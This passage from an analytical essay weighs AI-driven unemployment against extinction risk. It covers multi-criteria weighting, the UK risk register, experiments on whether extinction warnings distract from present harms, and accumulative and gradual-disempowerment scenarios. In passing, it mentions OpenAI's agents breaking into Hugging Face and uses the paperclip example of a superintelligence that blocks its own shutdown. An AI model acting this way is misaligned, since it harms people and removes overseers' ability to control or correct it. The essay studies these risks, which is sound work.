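But a budget reveals much less about values than this example suggests. The minister's choice implies a rate only if she knows what each programme would achieve, and nobody knows this for AI safety. If she thinks the testing would achieve nothing, she can fund the retraining and still value a life at 1,000 occupations. Budgets also result from bargaining between departments, so one department may spend £20 million to prevent a death while another refuses to spend £100,000 to prevent one. No consistent ranking of harms could explain both decisions.

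The reply also doesn't show that scientists should choose the weights. Voters who dislike Bengio's priorities can't remove him as they could a minister. It would be sensible for scientists to estimate how likely and how large each harm is, and for elected politicians to decide how much each one matters. Even then, a government needs to know more than that experts disagree about loss of control. The report could have included a range of probabilities and the number of experts at each end of it, which wouldn't have required anyone to decide how many jobs are worth a life.

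### How multi-criteria analysis works

Multi-criteria analysis is a compromise between measuring every risk in a single unit and listing risks without ranking them. Analysts choose several criteria, give each a weight, and score every risk on each one. They rank the risks by weighted total, then change the weights to see whether the ranking changes. Experts can score the risks while politicians or a panel of citizens choose the weights, which helps separate disputes about facts from disputes about values.

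Here is an invented example with two risks and two sets of weights:

| Criterion | Mass unemployment | Loss of control | Weights A | Weights B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 5 | 80 | 30% | 60% |
| Lost occupations | 90 | 10 | 60% | 30% |
| Loss of self-government | 30 | 60 | 10% | 10% |

A score of 100 represents a million expected deaths or an expected loss of 100 million occupations. Loss of control scores 80 for deaths because a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction means 800,000 expected deaths. It scores 10 for occupations because of milder cases that people survive. The scores for self-government are judgments.

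With weights A, unemployment is the greater risk:

- Unemployment: 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 58.5
- Loss of control: 0.3 × 80 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 36

With weights B, the order is reversed:

- Unemployment: 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 33
- Loss of control: 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 57

If self-government keeps its 10%, the two risks are equal when deaths have a weight of about 45%.

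The weights still imply an exchange rate between jobs and lives. Under weights A, a million deaths are half as bad as 100 million lost occupations, so one death counts as much as 50 lost occupations. Under weights B, one death counts as much as 200. Usefully, anyone can work out these rates from the table and object to them. But the method can mislead people who choose weights without checking what the points mean. If 100 points represented ten million deaths instead of one million, loss of control would score only 8 for deaths, and unemployment would come first even with weights B.

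In this example, disagreement about probability matters more than disagreement about weights. If the chance of extinction is one in 1,000, loss of control scores 800 for deaths and comes first with either set of weights, but if the chance is one in 100,000, loss of control scores 8 and comes second with either set. With the other scores unchanged, the choice between weights A and B affects the order only when the chance of extinction is between about one in 20,000 and one in 5,000. Published estimates extend far above that range, so people who disagree about the probability would often get different rankings even if they agreed about values.

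Adding up the scores also assumes that enough harm by one standard can outweigh any harm by another. Someone who believes that no number of lost jobs could outweigh a risk to humanity's survival will reject this step, whatever the weights.

### The UK's matrix of unlike risks

Some governments do put very different risks on one scale. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is a public version of its classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. According to its *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register covers 95 risks, including pandemics, floods, terrorist attacks, interference in democracy and failures of the criminal justice system.

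Officials place each risk on a matrix with five levels of likelihood and five of impact. They assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They consider its impact on human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. They rate a pandemic, for example, as having a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5 to 25% over five years.

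The impact level names below come from the 2026 guide, and the figures for deaths and costs come from the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025). The last column divides the lowest cost in each band by the lowest number of deaths, a calculation the government doesn't make.

| Impact | Deaths | Economic cost | Implied price of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | 1 to 8 | millions of pounds | £1 million |
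| 2 Limited | 9 to 40 | tens of millions | £1.1 million |
| 3 Moderate | 41 to 200 | hundreds of millions | £2.4 million |
| 4 Significant | 201 to 1,000 | billions | £5 million |
| 5 Catastrophic | more than 1,000 | tens of billions | £10 million |

From one level to the next, the money rises tenfold but the deaths only about fivefold, so the implied price per death rises with each level. These prices assume that officials consider a given score equally bad whether it is for deaths or for money. They are at least closer than the Delphi table's $100,000 to the sums that governments commonly use.

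Such a scale lets officials compare unlike events. In the 2025 edition, public disorder, strikes and accidents involving dangerous goods all had a limited impact and a likelihood of 1 to 5%. The matrix has the usual faults of coarse levels, and officials assess malicious risks over two years but other risks over five. A cyberattack with a 4% chance over two years therefore gets a lower likelihood score than a flood with a 10% chance over five, although the two are about equally likely in any one year.

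Like the Delphi table, the register has no upper limit on its top level, so extinction would get the same rating as a disaster that kills just over 1,000 people. Because the register uses reasonable worst cases, it may leave out extinction altogether if officials consider it a highly unlikely extreme of some lesser risk. This makes sense in a document for emergency planners, who need to know how many hospital beds or water tankers to prepare. But preventing extinction is just as important even though no emergency service could respond to it.

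AI is not on the matrix because the government classes it as a "chronic" risk, a continuing problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The matrix covers only "acute" risks, which are sudden events that require an emergency response. AI affects the scores indirectly, for instance by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The 2026 guide describes several new technological risks, including cyberattacks on water systems and failures of data infrastructure, but not loss of control of AI.

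The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, first published in July 2025, covers 26 long-term risks without scoring any of them. Its stated reason is that estimates of probability and impact work less well for widespread, lasting problems. Officials instead reviewed research, held workshops about possible futures, and mapped how the risks might affect each other. The entry on AI discusses job losses and the resulting fall in income tax, biased decisions, fraud, disinformation and a possible arms race between countries, but doesn't mention loss of control. In 2023 the Government had acknowledged that it lacked the evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, although it noted that many experts considered one highly unlikely.

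In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control scenarios. Dan Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, made no commitment in his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*. He referred to the analysis of chronic risks and to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's separate AI risk register, which he said covers "the full spectrum of AI risks".

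Until 2020 the National Risk Register also included chronic risks. Earlier official guidance, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), shows that assessors compared them with sudden events by describing a chronic risk, such as modern slavery, as an increase over a set period. The same method could place job losses from AI on the matrix. If 500,000 people lost work that paid £35,000 a year, their lost pay would total £17.5 billion in the first year, enough for the top level of impact. A loss of control over AI would also reach that level, whether it killed just over 1,000 people or everyone. The risks would then differ only in likelihood on the matrix, so an official who thought the job losses more likely than not and extinction very unlikely would have to rank the job losses higher.

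## The Zurich experiments: do extinction warnings hide present harms?

Governments that never rank the risks of AI still have to choose which ones to hold hearings on, and the worries of voters and journalists influence that choice. Many critics think that warnings of extinction distort it. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It also called fearmongering about existential risks "not constructive", in a line that *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes. Philosophers call this the distraction argument. It has four premises:

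1. Warnings of extinction draw attention, money and lawmakers' time towards future AI.
2. Attention, money and time are limited, so part of what extinction gains comes at the expense of harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions, fraud and lost jobs.
3. Those harms therefore do more damage than they otherwise would.
4. The extra damage is worse than whatever the warnings prevent.

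Critics often leave the last premise unstated, but without it the argument doesn't show that anyone should stop talking about extinction.

The two causes can compete for attention to different degrees. Let d be the amount of attention that present harms lose for each unit that extinction gains. If a legislature replaces a hearing on hiring software with one on extinction, d is 1. If it keeps the hiring hearing and adds one on extinction, d is 0. If the extinction hearing makes members curious enough to hold an extra hearing on hiring software, d is −1.

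Even when d is positive, an extra dollar spent against extinction does harm on balance only if

d × (good a dollar does against present harms) > good a dollar does against extinction.

Suppose a dollar does twice as much good against present harms. If d is 0.3, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 1, so the warnings are still worthwhile, ignoring what the other 70 cents would otherwise have bought. If d is 0.8, the left side is 1.6 and the warnings do more harm than good. Someone who considers extinction practically impossible will put the right side near zero, so any money drawn away from present harms is a loss. Much of the disagreement about distraction is therefore about how likely extinction is.

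### Five headlines and three questions

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction warnings distract the public from AI's present harms. If they do, people who have just read some should be less concerned about those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports the three online experiments, which involved 10,800 people.

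| Study | Date | Participants | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | capability |
| 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | likelihood and impact |
| 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | capability, likelihood and impact |

Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. The rewriting may also have removed some of the sensationalism that critics complain about.

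Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. To rate capability, they judged how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. After Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred.

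The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
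| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. It needs adjusting because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those would look significant by chance.

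Only one of the seven rows about immediate harm shows the negative effect that distraction would produce. In Study 2, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. The larger Study 3 found a small rise instead. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. The two studies aren't perfectly comparable, because half of the people in Study 2 were British and each participant rated one statement of each type, whereas everyone in Study 3 rated all of them. The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than its results support. Hoes and Gilardi summarise the results more carefully as no consistent evidence of distraction.

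They also report that immediate harms remained people's main concern whichever headlines they had read. In Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

That equality is odd if the ratings are meant to measure how bad the outcomes are. One explanation is that the scale stops at 10, so someone who gives mass job losses an 8 can rate an existential catastrophe at most a quarter higher. Participants may also have understood "significant" as important to them personally, or have found it hard to imagine the end of humanity as an event with an impact. Ratings like these can be used to test whether a headline changes people's concern, but not to measure how much worse extinction is than unemployment.

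### What the experiments leave out

Participants rated their concern about each risk separately, so they could give extinction a higher number without lowering another. The experiments therefore show that worry about one risk doesn't automatically crowd out worry about the other, but they don't test what happens when people have to divide something scarce, such as a parliamentary committee's ten free afternoons. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the outcomes and to support a petition for responsible AI development, but their published test of distraction is based on the separate ratings.

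The control group also wasn't new to the subject. In May 2023, nine months before Study 1, prominent AI researchers and executives had signed a much-publicised statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. If a year of such coverage had already reduced people's concern about biased software, it would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups wouldn't reveal it. The experiments measure the effect of five more headlines on one occasion, so they can't detect an effect that builds up over months.

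News coverage can also distract people without changing their opinion of what they read. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about hiring software, so its readers never learn about the software. The experiments collected ratings from members of the public, not from editors, foundation staff or legislators. A foundation could move $10 million from fraud research to superintelligence research without any change in public concern about fraud.

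In a University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further and takes the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. It also points out that Hoes called the existential scenario "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, so any bias she had probably ran against the finding. That is a fair reason to trust the finding, but not to apply it to budgets and laws.

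Campaigners who do fear extinction complain instead that the warnings don't work. According to CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on how to talk about AI risk, messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Messages about something closer to them, such as losing a job, raise more concern. If this is right, extinction warnings have stirred too little public energy to take much away from present harms.

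### Eighteen risks on the same sliders

Hoes and Gilardi used ratings to detect a change in opinion, but an earlier survey had made an early attempt at a common scale by using them to compare the risks themselves. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts in October 2023 about 18 risks, ranging from loss of privacy and economic instability to terrorist attacks, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction.

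For each risk, respondents used a slider running from 0 to 100% to show how likely they thought it was in the next decade or two. They used another to rate its impact on society, with evenly spaced labels for negligible, minor, moderate, major and catastrophic. For extinction, the impact question was "How impactful do you think human extinction might be for society?"

Both groups considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, but much more damaging. This differs from the Zurich result, where the impact ratings were about equal. The slider's labels may explain some of the difference, since they marked the top of the scale as catastrophe.

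The paper reports the gaps as regression coefficients, −1.489 for likelihood and +0.958 for impact. If these are log-odds, as is usual for the type of regression that the paper describes, they can be turned back into positions on the sliders. Where an ordinary risk scored 50 on both, an existential one would have a likelihood of about 18% and an impact of about 72:

| | Likelihood | Impact | Likelihood × impact |
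|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| Existential risk | 18% | 72 | 13 |

Multiplying the two ratings makes the ordinary risk the greater one. But a catastrophe is only twice as far from zero on the slider as a moderate harm, and averaging the five levels of the Delphi study has the same flaw. With these ratings, the existential risk is greater if an existential outcome is more than 2.7 times as bad as the ordinary one, and hardly anyone who thought about it would put extinction below that.

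Voters rated both likelihood and impact higher than experts did, and the gap was larger for impact (a coefficient of 0.649, compared with 0.306 for likelihood). They were also more worried about terrorists using AI, considered existential risks more likely, and were more inclined to slow development. More than half of each group wanted international bodies to manage the risks. Only about 26% of voters and 15% of experts would leave this to technology companies.

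Voters who thought AI was more likely to cause a financial meltdown also tended to think it was more likely to cause a civilisational catastrophe, with a correlation above 0.5. This fits the Zurich finding that worrying about one AI risk doesn't make people worry less about others. The correlation is weaker evidence than an experiment, since generally anxious people may rate every risk as more likely.

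The expert results are less reliable than the voter results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 people who had published machine-learning papers, and 1.5% agreed to take part, so unusually worried or unusually relaxed researchers could easily have dominated the sample. The voter sample was small but weighted to match the electorate.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that policies might best calm public concern by balancing effort among all classes of risk, which they say effectively nullifies the debate over near-term and long-term harms. This is reasonable advice for a politician who wants to reassure people, but it doesn't show how to reduce the most harm, because neither slider measures what a safeguard would achieve. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study would also have spread their attention widely. After weapons and cyberattacks, the risks that most often worried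 them were power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

Opinions may have changed since 2023, and not all later surveys ask about both kinds of harm. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. The organisers asked the audience, before and after the talk, how likely an AI catastrophe was and how much priority it deserved. People who choose to attend such a talk aren't typical voters, and because the survey covered only existential risk, it can't show whether concern about other harms fell.

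### Money, agendas and laws

Critics of extinction talk have mostly worried about institutions, on which the Zurich experiments provide the least evidence. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the critics' case as four supposed effects of extinction talk. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would draw effort away from present harms.

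| Alleged effect | Reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. |
| Technology executives dominate policy and push for self-regulation | They were already powerful, and industries such as tobacco have usually played down their risks. |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | Google took a biased image generator offline in 2024 because present failures damage its brand. |
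| Politicians legislate for future AI | In 2024 Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. |

The paper calls the argument "largely unsupported". It also cites evidence from 2023 that public interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it had held steady or grown. One of the paper's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development that year, so the conclusion suits his employer.

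The replies work against anyone who claims to have proved a distraction, but they don't prove that none occurred. California's deepfake bills show that lawmakers were still dealing with present harms, but they might have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Newsom's veto is also a dated example, because he later signed SB 53, so California now has laws on both kinds of harm. We would expect that if d were zero, but also if d were 0.5 and legislators had dropped a few fraud bills. Steady funding for AI ethics is similarly ambiguous, because if companies deploy far more AI while the money for studying its harms stays the same, there is less money for each harm.

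Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. A developer who worries about bias might spend money removing prejudiced text from the training data, even though this might do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe. But they doubt the trade-offs are large, and note that rules for today's systems may also make future ones safer.

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) see a much bigger problem. They argue that the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, which were meant to set the international agenda, gave speculative catastrophes priority over the discrimination, privacy violations and exploitation of workers that researchers had already documented. To show what was missing, they review 167 academic works and sort the harms these describe into 14 categories,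 covering individuals, society and the natural world.

This shows that there was plenty to discuss besides extinction, but not how much time the two meetings gave each subject, or whether they would have discussed discrimination more if extinction had not come up. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international summits naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than local air pollution. That answer works for one summit, but less well if governments then model their national policies on that summit.

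Domínguez Hernández and colleagues are more persuasive about who sets the agenda. They describe a company that discovers racial bias in the software it uses to screen job applicants. Civil rights groups see a violation of people's rights, whereas the company may see a danger to its reputation. Both would call it a risk, but they would measure it differently. If the people harmed most rarely take part in these discussions, officials may adopt a measure that leaves out most of what those people lose, whether or not anyone has warned about extinction.

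*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords warned policymakers not to let exaggerated fears for human existence distract them from more immediate issues. The Lords committee named cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation as such issues, though it did not rule out catastrophic risks. The essay adds that focusing on immediate harms isn't enough for poorer countries either, because people in rich countries usually decide which of those harms count.

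### Ranking by strength of evidence

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) proposes prioritizing AI risks by whether anyone has observed them. Level 1 covers displaced workers, biased systems and concentrated power, which he says governments should deal with now. Level 2 covers misaligned superintelligence and AI that repeatedly improves itself, which he considers speculative. He argues that mixing the two levels misdirects money, lets dominant companies pose as the only credible guardians of safety, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

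The rule is simple and doesn't require weighing jobs against lives. But it ranks harms by the quality of the evidence for them rather than by their size, so a small, well-documented harm would outrank a 5% chance of an unprecedented disaster, however large. Societies don't normally reason this way about nuclear war or new pandemics.

El Louadi's own entries also mix present harms with predicted ones. As evidence of displaced workers, he cites a forecast that more than 300 million jobs are "at risk", not a count of people who have lost work. Some of that forecast depends on the same future progress in AI that he considers speculative when it leads to superintelligence.

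He argues that 60 years without an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond human ability, should make people more sceptical. In Bayesian terms, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if one of them made it more likely:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if the danger is real) ÷ P(observation if it is not).

If such an explosion requires machines close to human ability, nobody would have seen one in 1975 or 2005 whether or not the danger is real. The ratio for those decades is therefore 1, so they don't change the odds. Only recent years can change them much. El Louadi's record stops in November 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in wasn't an intelligence explosion, but it makes it harder to defend a clean division between observed harms and speculation about loss of control.

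### Should one field study both?

The two groups of researchers rarely work together. Those who study bias, privacy and misinformation have their own conferences and usually describe their subject as ethics or fairness, while "AI safety" often refers to catastrophes from future systems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think this division is a mistake. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety "just in case it is aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from AI's development and deployment.

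By that definition, a study of biased hiring software is as much a part of AI safety as a study of deceptive superintelligence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that many safety researchers would agree if asked, but often talk and act as if only catastrophes counted. The label matters because it affects who gets grants, whose papers students read, and whom governments consult as safety experts. This is a more practical version of the distraction argument, in which the damage comes from who counts as an expert rather than from what the public fears.

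They argue in part that work on the two kinds of harm is continuous. Their survey of the field gives several examples of methods that serve both. Researchers who examine a model's internal workings may be looking for deception or for discrimination that its outputs don't reveal. Developers who filter training data can remove both hateful text and instructions for making weapons. Where methods overlap like this, d can be negative, because a grant for one purpose also helps the other.

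The overlap has limits. Knowing how a model represents a job applicant's race won't help an official design unemployment insurance, and much of the work on economic harm needs labour economists, not computer scientists. Combining the two subjects into a single field could also make it easier for the more glamorous one to take funding now reserved for the other.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want funders to judge each project on its merits, without arbitrary distinctions between types of harm. But a funder with only one grant to give still has to decide whether less discrimination in hiring is worth more than a slightly lower chance of extinction. The choice would be easier if present harms could build up into an existential catastrophe, as some philosophers believe.

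### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

In September 2026 an extinction warning reached far more people than any experiment could. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the audience for his posts at 100 million. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Both men added that current models pose no threat of extinction.

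Critics revived the distraction argument within days. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that constant attention to the end of the world had made AI's existing harms worse. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, still thought Coxon had usefully revealed how people at the two companies think. Ball (2026) was less charitable in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, and in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* he described the extinction story as one the industry itself had imposed. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) made the commercial version of the charge, that a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity sounds worth enormous investment.

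There are reasons to doubt that this warning was a sales pitch. Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* notes that politicians responded by calling for hearings and pauses, which could hurt both companies as they prepare to go public. It adds that whistleblowers can build good careers on speaking out, though this doesn't make them wrong. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* notes that the critics who dismissed the warning as a scare were mostly on the left, and raises the concern that they dismissed it too easily.

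The companies' behaviour is harder to interpret. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* notes that firms calling for governments to take more responsibility are often the same ones pressing for more data centres, which compete with ordinary people for electricity and water. Here, it seems that talk of a distant danger could hide a present one. The contradiction could also be ordinary corporate inconsistency, unrelated to extinction warnings.

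The motives behind a warning don't determine whether it distracts from present harms. A warning might crowd out all other news about AI even if it is sincere, and reporters might respond to a cynical one by looking for people AI has already harmed.

The episode supports the first premise, since the warning won attention, including from politicians. It offers much less evidence on whether present harms lost any, and a few examples suggest they may have gained some. Two weeks after the resignation, Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) used the debate about a future catastrophe to introduce the damage AI is already doing. Marcus discussed Coxon alongside a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that AI is making mathematicians less willing to share their work, which few people outside mathematics would otherwise have heard about. But these articles probably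 reached a small fraction of Coxon's audience, and their authors write about such harms anyway.

A proper test would also measure attention to other harms. Suppose newspapers published 200 more articles about extinction in the month after the resignation than in a normal month, and 20 fewer about fraud, bias and jobs. Then d would be 0.1 for press coverage, provided nothing else had changed. But the Hugging Face break-in was still in the news and would have drawn reporters towards loss of control even if Coxon had kept his job. The hearings that politicians called for would be a better source, because we could count the questions about extinction and about work in the transcripts.

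## The accumulative account: economic disruption as a route to existential loss

Present harms and extinction could be stages of the same disaster, not only rivals for attention as in the distraction argument. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe.

On the decisive hypothesis, one abrupt event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard example is a superintelligent system, told to make as many paperclips as possible, that takes the resources people need to live and prevents anyone from switching it off. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until one more shock causes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission has almost no effect but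 the combined effect may be irreversible.

Mass unemployment and extinction can be separate entries on a list of risks if only decisive catastrophes are possible. But if harms accumulate, unemployment is also one of the causes of extinction and should be listed as such.

### Five harms and a power failure

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, in which several familiar harms grow worse at the same time:

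- **Manipulation.** AI assistants tailor propaganda to each person, and each success makes the next attempt easier. Fakes are so common that rational public debate becomes nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity.** Criminals take over household devices and combine them into networks that can attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens, and people can't tell whether a message from a friend is genuine.
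- **Surveillance and lost rights.** Governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Many people stop saying what they think.
- **Economic destabilisation.** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI does most of the new work too. Companies resist the taxes that would pay for a universal basic income. The richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth, and trade has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

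Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people divided and distrustful, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

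In her introduction, Kasirzadeh writes that a "modest perturbation" could be enough to set off such a collapse, but the attack in the scenario is a large one, spanning three continents. The Loss of Control Playbook put the cost of a much milder event, a partial three-month blackout in the US and the EU, at $2.26 trillion in today's comparatively stable world. The scenario makes it plausible that a society without savings or trust would suffer far more from a large shock, but it doesn't show that a small one could make it collapse.

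The final step, from war to permanent collapse, is also weakly supported. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most economies were growing again within a year or two.

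### When institutions no longer need people

Unemployment might also lead to an existential catastrophe without a final shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state little by little, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

The argument starts from why institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Another, easier to overlook, is that institutions can't function without human work. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by providing it, and because she earns money by doing something useful for others. If AI does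 the work more cheaply, companies have less reason to pay people, and people have less money with which to influence companies.

States depend on people too. They have needed educated workers to pay taxes and motivated soldiers to fight, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to shoot protesters. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and can often ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. If AI also handled its surveillance and much of its policing, protests would put much less pressure on it.

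This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it. Companies replace workers with AI and armies adopt it because their rivals do. Young people stop training for occupations that they expect AI to take over, which makes employers even more dependent on AI.

The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state governs. In the absolute form, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the absolute form as a chain from capable AI to its widespread use, then to the loss of paid work, and finally to unmet basic needs. Its suggested remedies come late in the chain and include ensuring that people's needs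 are met whether or not they have work.

A basic income would do this, but Kulveit and colleagues think it would move the problem rather than solve it. Citizens who pay taxes have some leverage over the government, but if they come to live on its payments instead, they lose some of that leverage and the government gains leverage over them.

In the extreme case, AI-run companies handle mining, energy, manufacturing and transport, and trade mostly with one another. Once they can maintain and expand this economy without human workers or customers, people have nothing left to bargain with. People need breathable air, clean water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines can work under the sea or in space. The companies could therefore make the planet uninhabitable as a by-product of doing business. No single developer would have decided to build such an economy, so probably nobody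 would have made sure that people could survive it.

This scenario requires the large assumption that governments will keep protecting the companies' property but fail to enforce limits on their pollution. The argument about states that no longer depend on their citizens is meant to justify this assumption.

Relative disempowerment would barely show up in the economic measures used in earlier sections. GDP could grow quickly throughout, so a model like Jones's would show a gain. Wages might not provide a warning either. In a simple simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first phase of automation and then collapse before automation is complete.

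### The hidden part of a depression's cost

If an ordinary harm makes an existential catastrophe more likely, its full cost is larger than the damage it does directly. In an invented example, AI causes a depression, D, with a direct cost of $16.7 trillion, the Playbook's estimate. Let E be an existential catastrophe, and suppose that

P(E | D) = 1.1% and P(E | no D) = 1.0%.

The risk is a tenth of a percentage point higher with the depression than without it. If the depression causes the whole difference, its full cost is

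direct cost + [P(E | D) − P(E | no D)] × cost of E.

The second part depends on how much E would cost:

| Cost of an existential catastrophe | Cost of the added risk | Full cost of the depression |
|---|---|---|
| $543.5 trillion, the Playbook's price | $0.5 trillion | $17.2 trillion |
| $16 quadrillion, at $2 million per life | $16 trillion | $32.7 trillion |
| $80 quadrillion, at $10 million per life | $80 trillion | $96.7 trillion |

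A scale that counts only lost output omits more than four-fifths of the depression's cost at $10 million per life, but only about 3% at the Playbook's price. In all three rows, the existential catastrophe is extinction. If people survived but permanently lost their influence, the value of a statistical life would be the wrong measure, and there is no agreed price for that outcome.

The example also assumes that the depression causes the extra risk. Rapid progress in AI could cause both a depression and an existential catastrophe. Extinction would then be more likely in worlds with a depression even if the depression added no risk, in which case preventing the depression would save only the $16.7 trillion. If the depression caused a fifth of the extra risk, the risk it added would cost $16 trillion at $10 million per life, not $80 trillion.

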